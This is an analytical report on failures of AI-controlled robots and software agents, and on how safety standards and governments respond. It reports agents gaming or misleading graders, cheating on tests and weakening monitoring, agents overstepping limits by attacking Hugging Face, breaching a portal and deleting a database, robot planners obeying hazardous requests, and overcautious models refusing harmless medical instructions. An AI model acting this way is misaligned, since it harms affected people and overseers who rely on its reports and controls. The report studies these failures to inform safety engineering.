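A bystander would have missed many of these failures. In another test on the G1, harmless inputs or direct commands led the system to issue 1,783 movement commands, but motion-capture equipment detected only 831 of the resulting actions. Most of the others failed because the robot was in the wrong position, such as sitting when it was told to walk. The same mistake could be dangerous when the robot was standing, but the earlier near miss would appear only in its logs.

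### Clumsiness or poor judgement?

Robots fail at ordinary tasks mostly because those tasks are physically hard. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight coding agents on simulated robots. The agents could move the robots step by step, write programs to control them or train new control software. On 456 hard tasks, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 34% of the time when it could use only the robot's sensors and normally could not start again.

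Other AI agents then labelled the causes of 4,772 failures. They attributed 68% to control errors, such as poor grasps and badly planned movements, and 12% to cognition errors, such as misperception and bad planning. They gave no cause for 21%. They could assign two causes to the same failure.

These labels are weak evidence. The agents that wrote them worked from videos and logs, and the researchers acknowledge that they often couldn't tell a wrong estimate of an object's position from a wrong movement. If a robot's hand closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, the fault may be in the camera or in the motor controller.

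A controlled comparison on 391 of the tasks is more informative. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time under normal conditions, 45% when it knew the exact position of every object, 53% when it had unlimited retries, and 68% when it had both. Knowing the positions therefore helped a good deal but left many failures.

Giving GPT-6 Astra exact positions helped least with delicate work, such as assembling parts or catching a ball. Of the tests it had failed at a step that needed precision, it passed 21% with exact positions and 19% on a second attempt without them. Unlimited retries raised the share to 36%, which suggests that the agent needed practice more than better vision.

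Judgement matters more when the task is dangerous. *Embodied First Exam* includes a set of tests in which agents must refuse hazardous requests but complete similar harmless ones. The labelling agents attributed at least 28% of the failures in this set to cognition, compared with less than 8% in ten of the other sets.

Sun and colleagues found that misidentifying an object was the most common problem in their transcripts from the real robot. One model took the doll for a white bag. But naming the objects in the simulation didn't increase refusals, so better perception alone probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable read the warning labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those. In the 174 trials where a model agreed to heat the pressurised can, the model's notes never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models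 cite those risks in chat.

Models also seem to check for danger mainly at the start of a task. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after the robot had started the task, and in most of those 12, the sign of danger was already clear in the first image. A robot that checks only at the start could miss a child who walks up halfway through the job.

Fast tasks make this worse. When the simulated world in *Embodied First Exam* kept moving while the agents were thinking, the agents wrote programs to control the robot in 97% of the sampled attempts. Such programs can react within a fraction of a second, but only to hazards the agent anticipated.

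Early records of robot failures will therefore probably contain mostly missed grasps, falls and collisions. As robots become more skilful, dangerous requests that they carry out correctly should make up a larger share of failures. Coding agents' failures have already shifted in a similar way, from writing faulty code towards not following instructions.

### Does it matter whose model it is?

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as planners for a simulated hospital robot. Each model could choose from 11 skills and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an alarm or stealing supplies. On average, the models' responses violated a principle of medical ethics 54.4% of the time. Models were more likely to follow harmful instructions that resembled normal orders, such as changing the settings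 on a medical device, than instructions to steal or smash things.

| Model family | Developer | Can anyone download it? | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic, United States | No | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google, United States | No | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI, United States | No | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | Yes | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google, United States | Yes | 64.4% |
| Llama | Meta, United States | Yes | 80.7% |

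The three safest families are American, but that doesn't mean American models are safer in general. Alibaba's downloadable models did about as well as Google's and better than Meta's. The main divide was between downloadable models and closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The median violation rate was 72.8% for downloadable models and 23.7% for closed ones. Among the downloadable models, newer and larger ones did better, and family made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for age and size. They tested no closed Chinese models, so the study can't show how those would compare.

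Across all 72 models, refusing harmful instructions had no clear relationship with refusing harmless ones, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything. Some models were very cautious, though. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions, and such refusals could also hurt a patient who needs help. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced the violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it made one of them refuse 96% of harmless instructions.

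Nakao and Takemoto didn't give the models the same requests in chat, so their results don't show that robot control weakened the refusals. They also evaluated only the plans, and used another AI model to do it. Their comparison between downloadable and closed models is still useful, because robot makers may have practical reasons to prefer downloadable ones.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues point out that a robot that must work offline needs a model small enough to run on its own hardware. Running the model on the robot would also avoid the dependence on a connection that probably stopped the taxis in Wuhan. But small downloadable models tended to have the weakest refusals. A country that puts AI mainly into machines could therefore rely on less cautious models than a country whose office agents run in the cloud, wherever the models come from.

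Results from Huang and colleagues' refitted robots also suggest that nationality matters little for the type of failure. Invented goals were by far the most common problem with both the makers' software and Google's planner. The two totals aren't comparable, because the researchers wrote new instructions for Google's planner and gave it more movements to choose from.

Models refuse less when they control robots, but much of this effect may come from giving them tools, whether or not they have a body. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, most of the fall in refusals had already happened when a model only wrote a program to move the robot, without seeing any images. They also cite earlier studies in which refusals weakened when models worked as software agents. Weaker refusals on robots therefore don't necessarily mean that machine failures will appear before failures of office agents. If tools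 do explain much of the effect, safety training for chat is a poor guide to behaviour in both offices and factories. A fair comparison would test the same model as a software agent and controlling a robot.

### Would robots trained by reward chase scores?

Robots taught mainly by demonstration may be less prone to seeking scores than software agents trained by reward. This is an inference from how the two training methods work, not an experimental result.

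Training by demonstration adjusts a model until its movements match the recorded ones. Nothing in this process favours a trick that none of the demonstrators used. The model is likely to err by copying a movement badly or making a familiar one in the wrong place, as the robots that Chen and colleagues trained did. Training by reward reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the developer never intended, which is probably why later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more often with their grader.

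The argument applies less well to a robot whose planner is a language model, because developers often train language models by reward before using them to control robots. The robot might have learned its arm movements from demonstrations after its planner had already learned to seek scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nothing on the real robot, also tried to cheat in about one in eight of the British tests. Training that rewards finishing the task could explain both behaviors, but obeying a dangerous request isn't the same as seeking a score, and one model is very little evidence.

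Some robots already learn by reward. *Embodied First Exam* includes a football match between pairs of simulated humanoids. In the versions where agents had to rely on the robots' sensors, some agents were also given a graphics processor and training software. These agents used reinforcement learning to train the robots in 17 of their 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained control software. Agents without this equipment won none of their 20 attempts. Results like these give developers who want capable humanoids a reason to use reinforcement learning, although the two versions of the match differed in several ways.

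All five winning attempts by agents with full access to the simulator reused the opponent's walking software. The agents had permission to inspect the simulator, so this isn't evidence of cheating, but it means a win doesn't prove that an agent learned to make a robot walk. To guard against cheating, the exam's designers told an agent to try to pass each set of tasks without solving them before they added it, and fixed the grader if the agent succeeded.

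A robot that sought high scores could be as hard to recognise as the hypothetical AI that kept only the door of its furnace cool. Suppose training rewarded a kitchen robot whenever a camera saw a clear table. The robot might learn to push the plates off the far edge, out of the camera's view, and its owner would probably assume that its arm was clumsy.

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model to clear tables, one from demonstrations and one by reward, until they were equally skilled. They could then change the room so that pushing plates out of view earned a full score. If the copy trained by reward did this much more often, the training method would matter. If both did it equally often, the result would count against the hypothesis.

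The answer could affect when misalignment becomes visible in China. People at the training centre in southern China guide humanoids through simple tasks, so the robots learn largely from demonstrations. If the hypothesis is right, robots taught this way should show little score-seeking at first, but it could increase when their makers switch to training by reward, even if the number of robots and their jobs stay the same.

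## Which failures do the safety standards look for?

Machine-safety standards mostly deal with protective equipment that breaks, such as a sensor that no longer detects people. The documents that govern AI agents mostly deal with models that could do great harm even when nothing is broken. Engineers tend to test for and record the failures their rules describe, so a country's rules can affect which failures its engineers notice first, whatever the country deploys.

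### Putting a limit on failure

Functional safety starts with a list of hazards. For a robot cell, engineers might write down "arm hits somebody who has walked in". They assign each hazard a protective function, such as a light beam across the entrance that cuts the robot's power when somebody breaks the beam. They also decide how often the function may fail. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, divides a safety system into a sensor, a computer that decides and a device that acts on the decision, such as a brake. If any of them fails, the function can fail too.

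A failure is dangerous if it could stop a safety function from working when somebody needs it. A sensor beam that stops a robot for no reason has failed safely, although staff who are tired of false stops may bypass it.

IEC 61508, the general international safety standard, sets four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has two failure limits, and which one applies depends on how often the safety function is needed.

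| Level | Needed once a year or less: failures when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

The hourly limits apply to most functions that protect people from robots. The highest level in the machinery version of the standard is SIL 3, according to Pilz's *IEC 62061*.

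A large fleet can meet SIL 2 and still have many dangerous failures. Suppose 10,000 robots each run 5,000 hours a year, or 50 million hours in total. At SIL 2's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, up to 50 robots a year could lose the safety function. How many people get hurt depends on how soon somebody notices. Suppose also that a person steps into each robot's path once every 100 hours. The 50 failures would then lead to three or four accidents if staff tested the function every day, and nearly 50 if they tested it once a year.

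Nobody can confirm such a rate just by watching robots work. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The American company Agility Robotics has logged just over 65,000 hours with its humanoids, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, the company could only conclude that the rate is probably below one in 22,000 hours.

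Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from failure data on the parts. They also have to show that most failures would be harmless or would trigger a warning:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + dangerous failures that self-tests detect) ÷ all failures

For example, if 40 of a part's 100 failures are safe and self-tests detect another 45, the fraction is 85%. Under the rules that Rausand reproduces, a complex part such as a computer with that fraction can reach only SIL 1 by itself and needs a backup to reach SIL 2.

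These calculations cover random hardware faults. Rausand separates them from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and go away only when someone changes the design or how the system is used. A software mistake copied to all 10,000 robots is systematic, and so is a vision model's repeated failure to detect crouching people. Standards deal with such mistakes mainly through rules on how to specify, write and test software. The estimate of 50 failures excludes them, so it is least reassuring about the newest part of the robot.

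### How hard may a robot touch somebody?

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation. ISO (2025) published the third edition of Part 1 in February 2025, and European standards bodies adopted it the following month, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025).

People and robots can share a space if any contact between them stays gentle. A 2016 companion document, ISO/TS 15066, set contact limits for different parts of the body. A robot could press on somebody's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, reports that the 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates this document and replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is better because whether an arm could kill somebody depends on how it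 is used, including whether it holds a sponge or a knife.

Contact limits apply whatever made the arm move, so a force limiter would restrain a misaligned robot as well as a faulty one, provided the robot's software couldn't change the limiter's settings. But the limits cover only harm from the robot's own touch. The robots that Sun and colleagues asked to mix two incompatible cleaning products could have stayed within every force limit while filling the room with gas.

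### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. A 60-kilogram humanoid weighs about 590 newtons. If a quarter of that weight rested on somebody's chest, it would exceed the old limit, and the impact of the fall would be much worse.

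Functional safety theory allows for such machines. Rausand notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the equipment. In practice, maintaining that control is much harder than cutting the power, because the battery, motors, balance sensors and computer all have to keep working during the emergency. Each becomes part of the protective function and can fail dangerously.

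No existing safety standard fitted these robots when ISO received a proposal for a new one. The standard for driverless trucks excluded self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 didn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots didn't apply in factories. By June 2026 the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft, so experts could still change much of it. It covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces closed to the public. It leaves out home robots, and a separate part will cover installation.

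Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. That would mean publication in mid-2028. This date is more credible than the 2027 estimate on Humanoid Liability because Novanta takes part in the working group.

Companies are already designing humanoids to work near people without barriers. Agility's earlier humanoids had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, stops or sits down when it might otherwise hit somebody. A company executive told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse and build plexiglass walls around each one. But Digit 5 relies partly on AI to recognise that a person is near, so the protection may depend on a learned model, whose mistakes are the hardest to quantify with functional safety methods.

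Research also leans somewhat toward physical safety, which was the focus of most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025). There was less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

### China's standards for humanoids

China approved its first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. They are recommended rather than mandatory, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was trying to get 10,000 humanoids and other embodied AI systems into regular work by the end of 2026, so many early failures will happen before even the recommended standards apply.

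Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists some of the standards' requirements. Near people, a robot should move no faster than 0.5 metres a second, about half an adult's strolling pace. It must update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and compute a whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. One arm should grasp rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85%.

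Apart from the speed limit, these are mostly tests of ability. A robot can pass while failing to grasp one rigid object in ten, which is acceptable for sorting parcels but not for handing somebody a hot pan. E Lei, who handles standards at the centre that led drafting of the motion-control part, describes the figures as minimum requirements. A sixth standard sets up a common simulated test so that buyers can compare robots from different makers. The results will probably reveal weak grips and slow reactions well before they reveal a robot with the wrong goal.

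Mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invited comments on plans for nine of them, with a deadline a week later. Xinhua names three, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. These are proposals to write or revise standards, so the requirements could be a long way off.

The ethics proposal comes closest to dealing with misalignment. It would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, require users to confirm any intimate contact, and ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Suppose a maker trained a companion robot to maximise conversation time, and it learned to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving. That would break the ban on encouraging dependence, but electrical and mechanical tests would not detect it, because the robot's motors, sensors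 and software could all be working perfectly.

The ministry's humanoid committee also published an overall standards plan in February 2026, with help from more than 120 organisations, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. A draft guideline from August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and a unique identifier system for humanoids, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The identifiers could be more useful to accident investigators than many of the performance figures. If factories recorded them with each accident, investigators could see whether the same model or software version kept failing.

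### What Europe will require of machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with learning machines more directly than ISO 10218 does. If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function, the maker must bring in an independent body to certify it. It is debatable whether this covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it doesn't, many robots could avoid the outside check.

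The regulation also requires makers to keep such machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machines at all times. Software-based safety systems must log their safety-related decisions, and the logs must be kept for a year. These records would help investigators with the cases that are now hardest to classify. The rules apply to any machine sold in the EU, so a Chinese-made humanoid robot working in a German factory would have to meet them.

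Limiting a machine's tasks partly defends against misalignment, because the limit covers what the machine does regardless of why. But somebody has to define the task well. The hypothetical kitchen robot that cleared a table by pushing plates off the far edge would have complied with such a limit, because it stayed in its kitchen and, read literally, did its task.

### What the rules for agents look for

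AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a few very severe dangers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; destructive cyberattacks; expert-level autonomous work; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model because it deceives them or adapts to get around their controls.

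The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It listed models that undermine safeguards as a topic for further research. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to mislead their scorer, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

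None of these lists covers a failure like the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took little skill and threatened only one company and its customers. Machine standards start from everyday injuries and developers' frameworks from catastrophes, but the most common failures of office agents are neither. The main protection against them is ordinary practice such as backups and limited permissions.

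Compliance mostly means testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Developers who sign the EU code set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and usually have to let independent evaluators test the model. Testers called red teams try to provoke bad behaviour. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool that turns their findings into repeatable tests, so developers can check whether a later version has the same weakness. Factories regularly test their emergency stops in much the same way, but their engineers also have a maximum failure rate to meet.

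Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, deals more directly with models' everyday behaviour. It runs to 37 pages, and Microsoft wants it to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The second rule fits the failures of 2026 well, since many of the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported had worked around rules to complete their tasks.

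An emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power whatever the arm's software is doing. Microsoft's rule depends on the model complying, so it works only as well as the training does, and Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. Engineers could test the rule fairly easily by ordering a shutdown at thousands of random points during long tasks and counting how often the model resisted or delayed. Deciding how many failures are too many is harder, and Microsoft has not published a limit.

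### One accident and one attack

The 2018 death of an American worker inside a robot cell resulted from the kind of failure that machine standards handle best. Engineers have long known that someone may be inside a cell when it restarts, so they can fit a gate switch or a light beam, assign it a safety integrity level (SIL), and test it. The failure was probably in how people had fitted or used such protection, and an inspector would know what to look for. A developer's framework would not help, because the robot had no dangerous ability beyond strength.

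The attack on Hugging Face fits the frameworks for agents, which cover both cyberattacks and loss of control. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but continued it competently, and no part of the model had broken.

Machine-safety methods would still have been useful, because they apply to the model's surroundings as well as the model. "Agents reach the internet" is an obvious hazard to list for a test meant to run offline. The protective function is network isolation, backed by an alarm that somebody must answer. OpenAI had warnings in May and June but didn't understand them until July, whereas a protective system in a chemical plant would have shut the process down without waiting for anybody to understand the warnings.

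Numerical limits are possible for agents too. At the rate Tang and colleagues found, a company running 100,000 coding-agent sessions a day would have about 1,600 cases of hard-to-reverse damage a month. To cut that to one a month, the company could block irreversible commands with a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter would have to miss no more than one in 1,600 of these cases, which is in the range IEC 61508 sets for a rarely needed SIL 3 function.

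To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 4,800 realistic attempts with no misses. That is far easier than running robots for 3 million hours, since software can repeat a test overnight. So it is a little odd that numerical limits are common for machines but rare for agents. One good reason for the difference is that a light beam's failure rate doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, whereas a capable agent may look for commands the filter doesn't recognise. Test results would be even less reliable for agents that behave better when a task looks like a test.

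### Can hazard analysis cover a wrong aim?

Some safety engineers would object that this contrast is out of date, because hazard analysis no longer has to begin with a broken part. ISO 21448, a standard for cars, already covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. It covers failures like the Xiaomi crash, in which the driver-assistance system warned of a barrier only seconds before impact. STPA, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses people want to prevent. Analysts then ask which of the controller's commands could cause those losses if given at the wrong time, for too long, or not at all.

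STPA works naturally for agents. "Delete volume" is an unsafe command when the volume holds a live database, whatever the agent's motive. The analyst could require a delay or a second person's approval without deciding whether the agent was careless or misaligned.

The objection is right about harms that people can name and block from outside, which include most of the database deletions. It is weaker where the harmful action looks like ordinary work. An agent that writes a false report to please its grader uses the same permission as one that writes an honest report. Analysts also have to think of the route to harm in advance, and few would have predicted that agents would turn a shared software store into a message board.

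ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI systems by whether existing safety standards can deal with them fully, with extra measures, or not at all. Large language models seem hard to place in the first group, because nobody can yet list in advance all the ways they will behave. The report's advice isn't binding. A practical compromise is to let the learned model perform the task and put simpler equipment around it that limits force, speed, access or spending.

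That compromise depends on the protection being independent. Rausand treats a protective layer as independent only if no common-cause failure can disable it along with another layer. Engineers wrote that rule with shared power supplies and faulty sensors in mind, not a controller that might tamper with its own alarm, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring. A robot that uses one language model to plan its movements and a second copy to check them would also break the rule, because both copies could overlook the same child.

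## What did governments change after the first failures, and do others learn from them?

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits within a month of the Wuhan outage. Australia announced a new AI regulator about two months after learning that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. There is good evidence that these failures prompted the decisions. But the fears behind Chinese and American AI policy mostly predate the failures of 2026, and the details that would help one country avoid another's failure often stay secret.

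### China's permit freeze

In April 2026, three Chinese agencies called a meeting with officials from cities with robotaxi services or trials. The agencies told local governments to review their own operations and monitor safety more closely. China also stopped issuing permits for driverless cars, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new trials or enter new cities. Services that already had permits continued outside Wuhan.

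These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report appears in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The ministries did not respond to questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

The freeze lasted about three months. An industry-wide review finished in late June, and some cities were issuing permits again by 24 July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced it could carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. Regulators may know why Baidu's cars stopped, but no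 cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the review led to a fix.

Officials can freeze permits for reasons other than safety. Bloomberg attributes an earlier freeze, in late 2024, to protests in Wuhan by residents who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Smy had linked that freeze to a stoppage, so the evidence for an early mass stoppage in China is even weaker than it seemed.

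A draft traffic law, which China's legislature first considered on 25 August 2026, could have a more lasting effect. FintecDaily reports that if a car broke traffic rules while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would face the penalty, and a company that blamed something else would have to prove it. That would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep detailed records. A week before the legislature considered the draft, Baidu changed its terms so that passengers accept the risk of network and power failures when they book.

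There is no documented evidence that the Wuhan outage led to the draft law. FintecDaily says only that frequent accidents have pushed regulators towards stricter rules, and the industry ministry published draft safety requirements for self-driving systems in February, before the outage.

The United States imposed no comparable national freeze after Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, a failure very similar to China's. In April, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that robotaxi services would begin in six more American cities that year.

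### A lawsuit, a regulator and an accord

The table compares the freeze with three responses to failures of software agents. The times run from when the public or the government learned of the failure.

| Failure | Response | Time taken | Evidence that one led to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis stop in Wuhan, March | China freezes permits, April | Under 5 weeks | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
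| Agent breaches Australian portal, June | Australia accepts 18 recommendations, 10 November | About 8 weeks | The government ordered the review after the breach |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, July | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | About 17 weeks | The complaint centres on the attack |
| Several agent incidents, mostly 2026 | White House accord, 29 September | About 10 weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure | Timing and similar wording |

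Australia's response took five months, but the government was unaware of the problem for more than half that time. OpenAI learned of the June breach in August and didn't tell the government until mid-September. Wuhan's police knew about the stopped taxis the same evening. Governments can start responding sooner when a failure is visible, regardless of how much harm it does.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

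The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, even the company with the longest public list had disclosed at most about a third of its cases.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. The total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices, and a court order could affect future testing more than a small fine would.

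Other states had acted earlier. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Australia has proposed the broadest changes, although its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach minor. Information Age reports that a planned regulator could impose large penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The government is also considering making it a crime for AI developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

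These plans are less firm than they sound. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" making it mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Albanese said mandatory protections would be part of a bill due in 2027. The breach strengthened a campaign for AI safeguards that Albanese had already begun, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

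The White House accord commits six companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that this wording came after three of the signatories disclosed such incidents. The timing makes a connection likely but doesn't prove it.

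The companies later agreed to form the teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

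### What did officials fear beforehand?

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft China's AI Plus plan, said in September 2025 that the drafters had agreed "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*. The AI Plus plan deals with safety in a single item near the end and calls for "mistake-tolerant" ways of governing AI.

Some American officials have taken a similar view. CGTN (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had helped lead work on the American AI Action Plan, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". Both countries had officials who worried more about slow progress than about accidents, though neither remark shows what a whole government believes.

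China was also preparing for AI disasters. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee added "prevent loss of control" to the principles in its AI safety framework. The committee's emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels.

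All of this came before Alibaba's team described its misbehaving agent ROME in December 2025, so Chinese authorities didn't need a famous accident at home to take loss of control seriously. Expert warnings may have mattered more. In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese experts signed an international statement calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

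Zhou's remark is compatible with this work, since a government can push for growth and plan for disasters at the same time. But the safety framework isn't binding, and Zhang and colleagues write that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. The campaign to put humanoids to work, by contrast, gave local governments and state companies deadlines and required them to report progress. An official who had to choose between disaster planning and deployment would have clearer reasons to choose deployment.

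American policy priorities also predated the failures of 2026. ChinaTalk notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt with cyberattacks in much more detail than AI Plus did. The plan came out a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain its attention to hacking, though it may explain the accord's narrower concern about models that break into systems by themselves.

American policymakers have shown less concern about physical AI as such. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, but no robots or vehicles. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina, mentions factories as something AI could "revitalize". American road and workplace safety agencies investigate driverless cars and workplace robots, so a dangerous robot could get plenty of official attention without changing what AI policymakers worry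 about.

The kind of AI a country deploys does not reliably predict which failures its government fears. China's emergency guidelines cover generative AI services, even though the government heavily promotes robots. American officials worried about hacking before office agents caused their best-known failures. Early failures seem to have affected particular rules and investigations more than general priorities.

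### Taxis and models that cross borders

Baidu continued to expand abroad while its Wuhan outage remained unexplained. It began road tests in Switzerland in June, according to FintecDaily, and in London the following month. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (Lam, 2026) reports that Hong Kong had issued seven pilot licences covering 63 autonomous vehicles by June and was expanding tests, including Baidu's.

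Baidu may have privately told foreign regulators what went wrong. If it hasn't, they know that the taxis can stop together but not which fault to test for. They could still cut off a test car's connection and see whether it pulls over safely. The test would be worth doing whatever happened in Wuhan, but it might miss a fault that appears only when a thousand cars use the same server.

Waymo publicly explained its San Francisco stoppage more than three months before the Wuhan outage, but the explanation may not have helped Baidu's engineers much. Waymo needed to prevent a backlog of requests to remote workers, and a company could do that and still have its cars stopped by a lost connection.

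When a robot is exported, its software faults go with it. Huang and colleagues found that a Unitree humanoid could throw a punch because the name of the movement appeared in harmless computer code. A factory in Germany that bought the same robot with the same software would have the same problem. Its engineers could learn about the fault from the published experiment and check their own robot, but Baidu's foreign customers cannot do the same for what happened in Wuhan.

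AI models spread more easily than robots. If Alibaba fixed a fault in a new version of Qwen, an American company that had downloaded the old one would keep the fault until it switched. The developer of a closed model can update it for every customer at once, which can fix a fault or introduce a new one.

Outsiders can test a downloadable model for a reported fault without asking the developer for its records. But if a company has retrained the model or given it different tools, the test may produce a different result.

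### Who tells whom?

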